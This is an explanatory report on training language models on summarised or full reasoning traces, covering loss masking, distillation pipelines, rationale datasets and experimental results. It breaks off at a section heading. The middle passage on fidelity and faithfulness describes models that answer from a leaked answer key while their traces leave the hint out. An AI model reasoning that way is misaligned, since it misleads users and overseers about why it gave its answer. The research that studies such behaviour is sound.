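# Summaries of reasoning as training targets for language models

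## How a reasoning trace becomes a training target

A language model can learn from the reasoning behind an answer as well as from the answer itself. Developers collect reasoning written by a person or another model and train the model to produce it along with the answer. They often condense the reasoning first, from pages to a few sentences. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models learn as well from such summaries as from the full text.

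Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers commonly train models to do this through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward when a program confirms the answer. Many models write the trace in a reasoning block, which is a stretch of output between an opening and a closing marker, and give the answer after it.

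A model uses its reasoning trace as working space as well as a record. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass through a standard network has a fixed depth, however hard the question. The model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and build on it, so it can take more steps on a harder problem.

In distillation, a strong model can pass on some of its skill through its reasoning traces. The strong model, called the teacher, generates traces and answers. A second, usually smaller model, called the student, then trains on them by supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to predict the tokens of given target texts.

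There are several reasons to shorten traces before training on them. Long targets take more compute, and students tend to learn the length along with the skill. People who donate their own chat records may want to withhold detail for privacy, a case that *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) considers. Sometimes only a summary is available. OpenAI's API returns a model's reasoning in encrypted form with at most a readable summary, as Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) note in *CoT-Proxy*.

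### The loss and its mask

Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target text $y$. When the target includes reasoning, $y$ is the reasoning $r$ followed by the answer $a$. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the set of token positions that count and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student gives to the correct token $y_t$, given the prompt and all earlier tokens of the target. A correct token to which the student gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One to which it gives probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The context at each position is the teacher's text up to that point, whatever the student would have written there itself.

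The set $R$ normally leaves out the prompt. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that if a record has 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, about 95% of the terms in a full-sequence loss come from text that the user will supply anyway. Engineers therefore mask the prompt by replacing the label at each of its positions with a value that the loss function ignores, −100 by default in the PyTorch library. They usually also mask role headers, padding (filler that evens out lengths) and results from outside tools. They keep the token that ends the response so that the student learns when to stop. Prompt masking is the default for paired prompts and responses in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of an open-source training library.

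Masking a token removes it from the loss but leaves it in the input, so a student trained with the prompt masked still learns how the response depends on the prompt. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a method called SFTKey that masks the whole rationale and trains on the answer tokens alone. The student does not have to reproduce the rationale but still receives it as input, which would not be the case if the rationale were deleted.

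The loss gives every token in $R$ the same weight, whether it belongs to a decisive step or a throwaway remark. In a long trace, the answer is a tiny fraction of the tokens the student learns from. When an engineer averages the loss over the pooled tokens of many examples, longer traces also count for more, so a trace of 4,000 tokens has forty times the weight of a trace of 100.

### The usual pipeline

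The teacher first attempts a large set of questions with known answers. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so repeated attempts at the same question can produce different traces.

A program then extracts each final answer, for instance by searching for the phrase "the answer is", and discards traces whose answer doesn't match the known one. This filter takes little compute, but it checks only the final answer. A trace with faulty steps is kept if it reaches the right result, which happens by luck one time in four on a question with four options. The filter also leaves fewer traces for hard questions, because the teacher gets those wrong more often.

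Next a summariser, either the teacher or another model, rewrites each surviving trace. Its instructions vary widely. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, ask in general terms for a shorter version that keeps the essential steps, key insights and answer. The prompt in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* limits the summary to 280 characters and requires the concluding sentence in its original form, which presumably helps a program find the answer later. Kopiczko and colleagues ask for at most two short sentences on the writer's final view and next step, with any uncertainty preserved.

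The summariser's input matters as much as its instructions. Griot and colleagues give theirs the question, the trace and the answer. Kopiczko and colleagues supply only the trace, so that the summariser can't invent a reason for a decision already in its input. At the opposite extreme, the writer of a post-hoc rationale has the answer and explains it afterwards, perhaps without any trace.

Researchers then check the form or content of the summaries. Form checks are mechanical. Kopiczko and colleagues reject any summary that has more than 60 words, more than 400 characters or more words than its source, and after three failures they leave the example's summary empty. To check content, which requires reading the summary, Griot and colleagues had a separate model compare each summary with its trace in an audit of the finished data. This audit was useful because their pipeline attaches the verified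 answer after compression, so a summary that omitted a case or invented a constant would still make a well-formed training example.

Last, the student trains on the prompts and finished targets with the loss above.

### One problem, four targets

In an invented example, the teacher is asked, "A cinema has 14 rows of 9 seats, and 38 seats are empty. How many seats are full?" It first adds where it should multiply, then notices the mistake and corrects it. The table shows what an engineer could place before the closing sentence "The answer is 88." Each word, number, symbol and punctuation mark counts as one token. The compression ratio is the length of the shortened text divided by the length of the original trace, so a lower ratio means a shorter text.

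| Target | Text before the answer | Tokens | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | I need the number of full seats. There are 14 rows and 9 seats, so 14 + 9 = 23 seats. Then 23 − 38 is negative, which cannot be right. Wait, each row has 9 seats, so I should multiply. 14 × 9 = 126. Check: 10 × 9 = 90, 4 × 9 = 36, and 90 + 36 = 126. 38 seats are empty, so 126 − 38 = 88. Check: 88 + 38 = 126. Yes, 88. | 100 | 1 |
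| Summary | 14 rows of 9 seats make 14 × 9 = 126 seats. With 38 empty, 126 − 38 = 88 are full. | 25 | 0.25 |
| Truncated trace | I need the number of full seats. There are 14 rows and 9 seats, so 14 + 9 = 23 seats. Then | 25 | 0.25 |
| Answer only | (nothing) | 0 | 0 |

Real tokenisers give somewhat different numbers, and some split 126 into three tokens. Ratios in characters also differ from ratios in tokens, because tokens contain fewer characters in mathematics than in prose. In Griot and colleagues' data, one summariser's texts average 612 characters and 172 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 1,002 characters and 222 tokens on a set of medical exam questions.

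About 20 of the full trace's 100 tokens are spent on the false start, and another 33 on checking. Training on these tokens gives the student model an example of how to notice a wrong total and correct it, but it also raises the probability of the mistake, "14 + 9 = 23", just as it does the correction. The summary keeps only the two calculations that lead to the answer, so a student trained on it will write short, direct solutions without having seen an example of recovering from a mistake.

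The truncated trace is as long as the summary but contains far less of the solution. It ends just before the teacher finds the error, so the student must predict 88 right after a misleading sum that gives the cinema 23 seats. With no steps in the trace leading to 88, the student has to get there from the question in one step. Experimenters include truncated traces as a control to test whether summaries help only because they are short. If so, truncated traces of the same length should work as well.

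With the answer-only target, the student must also work out $14 \times 9 - 38$ without written steps, although this target contains nothing misleading. That may be feasible for this problem, but it usually isn't for one that needs thirty steps, unless the student has learned a shortcut.

### Where the reasons go

The table puts the reasons before the answer. In *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of fine-tuning on reasoning traces, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this order pre-thinking and describe it as the most common. The student generates the answer after the reasons, so it can use 126 when it computes 88. But an early mistake can also carry through to the end, and the answer can contradict the reasons.

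Post-thinking reverses the order, so the target opens with "The answer is 88" and the explanation follows. The student can no longer use the explanation to work out the answer, but training on it can still shape the student's parameters. In use, the student can stop after giving the answer. Chen and colleagues think this suits small models on simple tasks, where speed matters and errors in a written chain are frequent.

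A third arrangement splits each example in two. Each prompt starts with an instruction to give either the reasons or the answer, and the student trains on both tasks. According to the same survey, training is often more stable than with post-thinking. But the reasons and the answer come from separate outputs, and they fail to match more often than with pre-thinking.

Kopiczko and colleagues use another layout for agents, which are models that act over many turns by issuing commands. Their target is an empty reasoning block, followed by a short summary and then the command. The empty block is part of the masked context, so the student is never trained to leave it empty, and in use it fills the block with its own reasoning. Griot and colleagues put the summary inside the block, in place of the trace. Two experiments that both train on "summaries" can therefore differ in whether the student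 learns to write the summary as its private reasoning or as separate text after it.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and usefulness

People judge a summary of reasoning on three properties that are easily confused. Fidelity is how accurately the summary reports the content of its source trace. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reflects what produced the answer. Usefulness is how well a student model learns from the summary. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Griot and colleagues, for example, use "faithfulness" for the match between summary and trace, which this report calls fidelity.

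Suppose a model is given a quiz question about which of four metals has the lowest melting point: (A) tin, (B) lead, (C) zinc or (D) aluminium. The prompt accidentally includes a line from the answer key, "Correct: A". In its trace, the model lists the melting points, roughly 232, 327, 420 and 660 °C, and concludes that tin's is the lowest. It answers A. A summariser accurately condenses the trace to "Tin melts at about 232 °C, lower than the other three, so A."

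If someone changes the leaked line to "Correct: C", the model answers C, and its new trace gives zinc a melting point low enough to support that answer. The leaked key decided the answer both times but appears in neither trace. The first summary has high fidelity to a trace with low faithfulness, so comparing the two texts could not reveal the problem. The correctness filter would also miss it, since A is right.

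*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a flow of information from the prompt through the trace to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, there is a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. The paper also defines a trace as sufficient if it could in principle determine the answer. The list of melting points easily meets this condition, but the model still took the shortcut. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work showing similar behavior, in which models frequently answer from a hint in the prompt and leave the hint out of their traces.

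Whether the summary about tin is a good training target depends largely on the prompt. The melting points are correct and the inference is sound, so a student could learn some chemistry from it. But if the leaked line stays in the prompt, the student can lower its loss on the answer by copying the key, and may learn to do that. If an engineer removes the line, the student has to predict the same target from the metals alone. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) makes a similar distinction for traces at the time of use: a trace can improve a model's accuracy without showing when the model settled on its answer.

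An unfaithful summary can also be a more useful training target. For example, a cinema trace might contain two errors that cancel, $14 \times 9 = 116$ followed by $116 - 38 = 88$. The trace passes the correctness filter because its final answer is right. If a summariser changes 116 to 126 without noting the correction, it misreports the trace but gives the model correct arithmetic to learn from.

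A reader can judge fidelity by comparing the summary with the trace. Judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model, such as what happens to the answer when the leaked line is changed. Judging usefulness requires training a student model and testing it on new problems, and the result holds for that student. A student that reliably multiplies in a single step loses little if the summary omits "14 × 9 = 126", but a weaker student may need that line and perhaps the check after it.

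## Explanations by annotators and early teacher models

Before reasoning models wrote traces of thousands of tokens, researchers trained models on explanations that were short to begin with. People wrote the early ones, and from about 2022 language models wrote more and more of them. The student models were small by current standards, mostly between 100 million and 6 billion parameters, and developers have since moved on to long traces and reinforcement learning, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons are still useful because short explanations are easy to alter. Researchers moved them, scrambled them or cut them to a few words, then checked whether the student still learned.

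### What annotators wrote

*e-SNLI* (2018) added explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis by the researcher who collected the dataset, annotators saw both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using those words. For an invented pair, "A woman plays the violin" and "A woman is asleep", an annotator might highlight "plays" and "asleep" and write that nobody can play the violin while asleep. This is a post-hoc rationale, and it is already compressed, with no false starts, because the annotator was given the answer and didn't have to find it.

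*Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, reports that the highlighting rules differed by label. For a contradiction, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences, but for a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the second. These rules helped to filter out careless work, but they also mean that the position of the highlights alone reveals much about the label.

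Two other datasets contain explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. Rajani, McCann and colleagues introduced CoS-E, a collection of highlights and short free-text explanations, in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). They trained a language model to write similar explanations, supplied these to the model that answers the questions, and reported a 10% improvement on the best earlier result. *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (2021) introduced ECQA, which is more thorough. For each of 11,000 questions, annotators listed facts that support the right option and facts that refute each wrong one. Each question also has a free-flowing explanation.

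### Background knowledge and leaked answers

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared the CoS-E and ECQA datasets. In one example, the correct answer to a question about what you wait alongside in a reception area is "people". The CoS-E rationale, "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area", only turns the question into a statement. The ECQA rationale adds that you can't wait along with a motel, a chair or a hospital.

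Human raters judged the ECQA and CoS-E rationales for 120 questions. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA rationales supplied background knowledge that helps to answer the question, against 30.0% for CoS-E. But 83.3% of the ECQA rationales also leaked the answer, against 43.3% for CoS-E. One of the researchers then sorted all 1,221 rationales in the CoS-E development set. About 45% leaked the answer without adding knowledge, and 44% neither leaked the answer nor added knowledge (one reads, in full, "This word is most relevant"). Only 59 (4.8%) added knowledge without leaking the answer.

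Sun and colleagues next trained the 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5 to choose an option. The model read the rationale as part of its input and did not have to write one, so the experiment measures what a rationale contains and provides little evidence about how well it works as a training target. The researchers attached rationales to between 5% and 100% of the training questions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The sentences of each ECQA rationale were in random order.

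| Training questions with a rationale | CoS-E, rationale at test | CoS-E, none at test | ECQA, rationale at test | ECQA, none at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.11 | 57.00 | 54.95 | 57.00 |
| 5% | 72.53 | 53.78 | 86.35 | 54.05 |
| 30% | 77.43 | 53.12 | 95.52 | 52.85 |
| 100% | 78.46 | 48.24 | 96.56 | 38.08 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 5% of the rationales, and it disappears when the model has to answer without one. A model trained with every ECQA rationale scored 38% when tested without them, compared with 57% for a model that had never seen any. The model trained with rationales had apparently learned to find the answer in them and had learned less about the questions themselves.

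To rule out leakage, Sun and colleagues looked separately at the 59 questions whose rationales add knowledge without giving the answer away. They report that training with 5% of the rationales improved accuracy on these questions by 47%. This is a relative increase, from 40.68% to 59.89%, or from 24 correct answers to about 35. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the rationales, because the lower score belongs to a model that received rationales at test time but had never seen one in training. The first row of the table shows that adding this unfamiliar text lowered such a model's accuracy by 11 points on the full test set.

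QuaRTz provides cleaner evidence because each question comes with a general statement that doesn't identify the correct option, for example that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. A model without any statements scored 70.88%. It reached 81.51% with statements on all training and test questions, but only 67.86% with statements on 5% of the training questions. The knowledge therefore helped without leaking the answer when every question had a statement, but not when only 5% of the training questions did.

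Even the order of a rationale's sentences can reveal the answer. ECQA rationales always discuss the correct option first. A model trained on 5% of them in their original order scored 93.94% on test rationales in that order, but 76.66% when Sun and colleagues shuffled their sentences.

They also trained T5 to write the rationales itself. Models given these generated rationales at test time scored between 36% and 47%, while the model that used no rationales scored 57%.

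### Highlights that omit what a model needs

Highlights are an even more compressed account than a sentence, and they make omissions easy to measure. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested human highlights on six datasets. They measured sufficiency, which is how well a model can hold on to its prediction when it sees the highlighted words alone:

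$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_h)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $x_h$ is the highlighted part and $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction from the full text. If the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.9 from the full text and 0.3 from the highlights, sufficiency is 0.4.

Human highlights often scored poorly. In one example, the claim to check is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator did not highlight the album's title in the source passage. A person who has just read the passage knows which album the date belongs to, but the highlights alone don't give a model that information, and sufficiency falls to 0.005.

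The sufficiency score depends on the model as well as the highlights. For Wikipedia comments that contain no personal attack, the correct highlight is empty, but the score was still high because the model predicted "no attack" from an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore also compared accuracies. In four of the six datasets, a model that saw only the highlights, with or without training on such input, was more accurate than one that saw the full text. Keeping only the highlights evidently removed distracting text in those datasets, but it removed too much in the other two, which consist of film review snippets and Wikipedia comments.

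If annotators' highlights carry useful information, a model should gain from learning to reproduce them. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested this in *What to Learn, and How* with a model in which an extractor selects words from the input and a predictor answers from those words. They trained one version to select few words and another to match human highlights. They measured the match by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the extractor finds most of the highlighted words and selects few others.

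On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, training on human highlights raised F1 from 22.2 to 46.5, but accuracy barely changed, from 67.2% to 67.0%. On e-SNLI, F1 rose from 40.6 to 58.7 while accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.8%. Accuracy improved only on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where it rose from 88.3% to 90.7% and F1 rose from 22.6 to 68.4.

Corrupting the highlights helped to explain this. On MultiRC, a model that read only the human highlights scored 74%, against 68% from the full text. It kept some of that advantage until about 40% of the highlighted words were removed. Adding the same number of irrelevant words lowered the score much less. F1 weights missing and irrelevant words equally, so an extractor can raise its F1 and still leave out the word that decides the answer. Some highlights were also misleading. The model answered about a quarter of the examples wrongly from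 the highlights, and it would have got 27% of those right from the full text.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan then changed the training to penalise omissions more heavily, select whole sentences and mark the unselected words instead of hiding them. Accuracy on MultiRC rose to 71.2%, three points above an ordinary classifier. The gain was about one point on FEVER and a statistically insignificant 0.4 points on e-SNLI. Yet a model trained on both full texts and highlights had scored close to 100% on e-SNLI when it read only the highlights, which the researchers attribute to leakage from the annotation rules.

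In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) re-examined whether sufficiency predicts how much a model learns from highlights. They divided six datasets into 14 tasks and used four models of 110 to 160 million parameters. An extra loss term pushed each model's attention, the weights that govern how much it draws on each word, towards the highlighted words. Depending on the model, this raised the average score on six to eight of the 14 tasks. Most of these improvements held up across repeated runs for BERT, an older model for classifying text, but none did for GPT-Neo. The estimates are rough because there were only three runs per setting.

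Sufficiency did not predict where the highlights would help. BERT improved most clearly at recognising arguments, where its F1 rose by 14% on topics absent from training but by only 1% on familiar ones. On hate speech, the models mostly did better with all the words that any annotator had highlighted than with only those that every annotator had highlighted. This fits the earlier result that leaving words out did more harm than including extra ones.

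### Rationales that start from the answer

Human explanations are expensive, so researchers next had models write them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about ten worked examples. The model writes a rationale and then an answer for every training question, and a program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer. For each question it gets wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If it now reaches that answer, the researchers add its rationale to the training set without the hint. They then fine-tune the original model on all the rationales they have kept and use the result to start the next round.

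With the hint, the model samples its rationale $r$ from $p(r \mid x, a)$ instead of $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question and $a$ is the correct answer. The model is then trained to produce such rationales from $x$ alone. Hints are meant to let the model learn from hard questions, because without them it trains only on questions it can already answer and eventually stops improving.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

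| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the final score was close to the 73.0% of GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger that was trained only on answers. The hints also increased the share of training questions in use from about 70% to 87%, so it isn't clear how much of the last 3.7 points comes from the hinted rationales and how much from having more and harder questions. On GSM8K, hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions, too few to say much about their effect. Hints mattered most in adding long numbers, where they let the model learn several lengths at once instead of having to master one length before making progress on the next.

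Many of the rationales that passed the filter were poor arguments. In some, the model stated that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it, without giving a reason. Others contained true remarks about the topic that didn't support the answer. The problem is worst where guessing is easy, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions yield many bad rationales. Sampling more varied attempts instead of using hints produced more right answers from wrong reasoning. Even so, crowdworkers tended to prefer STaR's rationales to human-written ones from CoS-E.

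STaR's filter is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates the gradient

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_i = a_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{a}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\bigr]$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ are the model's rationale and answer for question $i$. The factor $\mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_i = a_i)$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so only successful attempts change the model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on the same signal. STaR itself survives as a point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as its main iterative baseline and notes a common cost of rewarding accuracy alone, which is that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

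### Separate losses for the label and the rationale

In STaR, the student is its own teacher. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used a separate one, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, to write rationales and labels for T5 students of 220 million to 11 billion. They split each example in two, with the prefix "[label]" for the answer and "[rationale]" for the reasons. The total loss is

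$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the rationales. In use, the student receives the label prefix and answers directly, so the rationales can help only through what they changed in the student's parameters during training.

Adding rationales raised the smallest student's accuracy on ANLI, a harder dataset of the same kind as e-SNLI, from 43.58% with labels alone to 49.58%. The gains were between one and three points on e-SNLI, CommonsenseQA and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. On e-SNLI, training with rationales on an eighth of the data gave higher accuracy than training without them on all of it. The quality of the teacher also mattered. ANLI accuracy was lower, at 48.15%, when the rationales came from a model with 20 billion parameters.

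Hsieh and colleagues also tried a single target, with the rationale followed by the label. This gave 43.50% on ANLI and 61.37% on CommonsenseQA, slightly worse than labels alone on both. The experiment doesn't separate two plausible causes. The student has to write its own rationale before it answers, and a small model's mistakes in the rationale carry over into the answer. The label is also only a token or two in a target of several dozen, so it contributes little to the loss, whereas the design with separate targets gives the label its own loss term.

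### Does the student learn the argument?

If rationales help a student that never writes them, it is unclear what the student learns from them. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* by damaging the rationales in controlled ways. Their teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given each question with its correct answer and explained the answer. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, each with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (two-option questions about physical comparisons).

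The position of the rationale changes what the student has to learn. For a target with the answer first, the log-probability splits into

$$\log p(a, r \mid x) = \log p(a \mid x) + \log p(r \mid x, a)$$

The first term is exactly what answer-only training would use. The second never feeds into the answer, because the student has already given it, so a damaged rationale can do only limited harm. With the rationale first, the split is

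$$\log p(r, a \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, r)$$

and the answer depends on the rationale. In training, that rationale is the teacher's. In use, it is whatever the student manages to write.

The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA in percent. The last column is the average gain over answer-only training, in percentage points, across all nine combinations of student and dataset.

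| Target | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.11 | 67.77 | 68.53 | 0 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.20 | 70.83 | 70.61 | 5.0 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.56 | 19.37 | 25.80 | −32.2 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.92 | 72.56 | 72.64 | 8.3 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.56 | 72.19 | 71.13 | 7.1 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 71.30 | 74.82 | 73.85 | 9.3 |
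| Answer, then the 15 tokens shuffled | 71.24 | 74.18 | 72.93 | 8.9 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.81 | 67.94 | 69.10 | 0.0 |

Placing the rationale after the answer beat placing it before in all nine cases. When the rationale came first, shuffling its tokens greatly reduced accuracy. Gemma-2B fell to 20.52% on QuaRel, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. When the rationale came last, shuffling lowered accuracy in all nine cases, but only by about a point on average. Word order may therefore have contributed a little, but most of the benefit remained even when the rationale was unreadable.

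To find the key tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output. It moves from a neutral input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token. They applied this to a GPT-2 that had learned to write the rationale before the answer, and kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each rationale. The average rationale had 36.3 tokens, so the compression ratio is about 0.41. One QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, and its rationale was reduced to "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". Students learned as much from these fragments as from whole sentences. Their average scores were slightly higher with the fragments, but the tables don't report how much scores varied between repeated runs,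 so a difference of a point means little.

Among the remaining controls, adding fifteen words close in meaning to the answer gave no benefit, so related vocabulary alone isn't enough. Putting meaningless filler tokens before the answer helped GPT-2 somewhat, up to about 11 of them, but never as much as a rationale, so extra computation explains at most part of the gain. When the rationale came after the answer, some benefit remained until more than 60% of its tokens were randomly masked, but when it came first, masking 60% left the student worse than one trained on answers alone.

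Words chosen by annotators helped GPT-2 less than words chosen automatically. Annotators picked up to 15 words from each of about 2,000 QuaRel rationales as necessary for answering the question. With those words after the answer, GPT-2 scored 67.06%, compared with 59.05% with answers only and 71.26% with the key tokens from integrated gradients. The annotators missed about 41% of the tokens that the automatic method chose. As with Carton and colleagues' highlights, people left out words that a model could have used.

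The students in this experiment seem to have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer, such as strength connecting bodybuilders to fast throws. They didn't need the argument that puts those ideas in order. Wadhwa and colleagues found some evidence of this in GPT-2. They used its intermediate layers to estimate how early the model favours its final answer. Students trained with a rationale placed after the answer favoured it several layers sooner than students trained on answers alone.

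This result covers only three datasets of multiple-choice questions that take about one inference each, and the researchers did not test mathematics. The rationales are also a weak test of reasoning before answering. The full rationale for the baseball question begins "The answer is B because", so a student states an answer before giving any reasons even when it writes the rationale first.

Calculations are different because later steps use the results of earlier ones, as in the cinema problem. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to add numbers digit by digit before answering, it reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a version trained only on answers. A summary could apparently work as a list of keywords for tasks like QuaRel, but for arithmetic it has to keep the intermediate results in a usable order.

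### Rationales written without the answer

Most of the rationales so far come from a writer who already knew the answer. Ye, He and colleagues (2027) argue in *Beyond Post-hoc Rationales* that this can harm the student. In their recommendation task, the model reads a user's history and predicts the next item by generating its three-token code. The usual way to add reasoning is to show a teacher the item the user chose and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Ye and colleagues reproduced one such recipe on a model with 8 billion parameters. For advertisements, the right item was among the model's 32 candidates 23.7% of the time when it answered directly, but only 16.2% when it reasoned first.

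They made three changes. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, now sees only descriptions of the items in the user's history. A version of the recommender lightly trained on reasoning then scores each rationale by how probable it makes the correct item, and the best-scoring half stays in the training set. Finally, an extra loss term covers only the three tokens of the item's code, because a long rationale would otherwise far outweigh them in the loss. With all three changes, the recommender did better when it reasoned first than when it answered directly for advertisements (27.3% success against 25.8%), products and short videos.

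Ye and colleagues then undid the changes one at a time in a smaller experiment that used half of the reasoning data and no other data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right item was among the 32 candidates.

| Version | Advertisements | Products | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 21.2 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| Teacher sees the correct item | 12.3 | 10.8 | 20.9 |
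| No filter | 20.6 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| No extra loss on the item | 15.5 | 13.8 | 13.6 |

Hiding the item from the teacher mattered most for advertisements and products. For short videos, it made a small difference and the extra loss made a large one. Post-hoc rationales therefore only partly explain why the older recipe did badly.

Ye and colleagues also calculated the average negative log-probability of the correct item's code after different rationales, where a lower figure means an easier prediction. After the teacher's own rationales on the training set, it was 3.50 if the teacher had seen the item and 4.26 if it hadn't. The post-hoc rationales scored better because the teacher wrote them to fit the item. The order reversed once the trained students wrote their own rationales. On the same training set, the figure was 4.50 for the student of the informed teacher and still 4.26 for the other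 student. On new users, it was 4.83 and 4.60, respectively. The post-hoc rationales did harm because they contained hints about the item that the student could not reproduce from the history.

The filter still uses the correct item, so the answer still affects which rationales the student trains on, but it no longer affects their content. Every rationale that passes the filter is one a model could write from the history alone. Kopiczko and colleagues take a similar precaution by giving their summariser only the trace.

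STaR's hinted rationales also came from a model that had been given the answer, yet accuracy rose when Zelikman and colleagues added them. These rationales were a small part of the training set, and they were written by a version of the model that was trained on them. Arithmetic also differs from predicting a user's next item. A sum has one correct answer, and a rationale written with that answer in view can still give a valid derivation that doesn't depend on it. But a browsing history is compatible with many next items, so a rationale for the one the user chose will often depend on information that isn't in the history.

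## Model-written summaries compared with full traces

Reasoning models write traces many times longer than the rationales in these early experiments, so a summariser has far more to remove. In June 2026, Griot and colleagues measured what a student model loses when it trains on a model-written summary of such a trace instead of the full trace.

The teacher models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted questions on mathematics, science, everyday reasoning and medicine. After the correctness filter, 283,335 traces remained from Qwen and 281,911 from gpt-oss. Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Ministral-3-14B then each summarised every trace. The table gives the results, with training tokens as counted for one of the students.

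| Teacher | Text | Mean length (characters) | Compression ratio | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Full traces | about 7,100 | 1 | 635 |
| Qwen | Llama-70B summaries | 1,008 | 0.142 | 102 |
| Qwen | Ministral-14B summaries | 613 | 0.086 | 74 |
| gpt-oss | Full traces | about 3,800 | 1 | 315 |
| gpt-oss | Llama-70B summaries | 793 | 0.210 | 81 |
| gpt-oss | Ministral-14B summaries | 554 | 0.147 | 69 |

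Token counts fall slightly less than text lengths because they evidently include the questions, which stay the same. Across all students, summaries cut training tokens to 12–30% of the original.

The students were Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. Griot and colleagues trained the first three with both full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Full fine-tuning updates all of a student's parameters, while LoRA freezes them and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. They used only full fine-tuning for gpt-oss-20B. The seven combinations of student and method, with three kinds of target and two teachers, give 42 runs. Six answer-only runs bring the main grid to 48.

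Training on summaries was 2.0 to 7.6 times faster in wall-clock time than training on full traces. The saving in GPU-hours was even larger for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter students, because their summary runs used four GPUs and their full-trace runs used eight. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B took 26.7 GPU-hours on the Qwen teacher's full traces and 4.1 on Llama-70B's summaries of them. But writing those summaries took 66.5 GPU-hours, so a developer would have to train about three such students to save that much compute. Ministral-14B needed only 9.2 GPU-hours to write its summaries, which is less than the saving from training one student. The larger saving comes when the trained model is used, because Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 223 tokens per question instead of 1,814.

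### Accuracy by student

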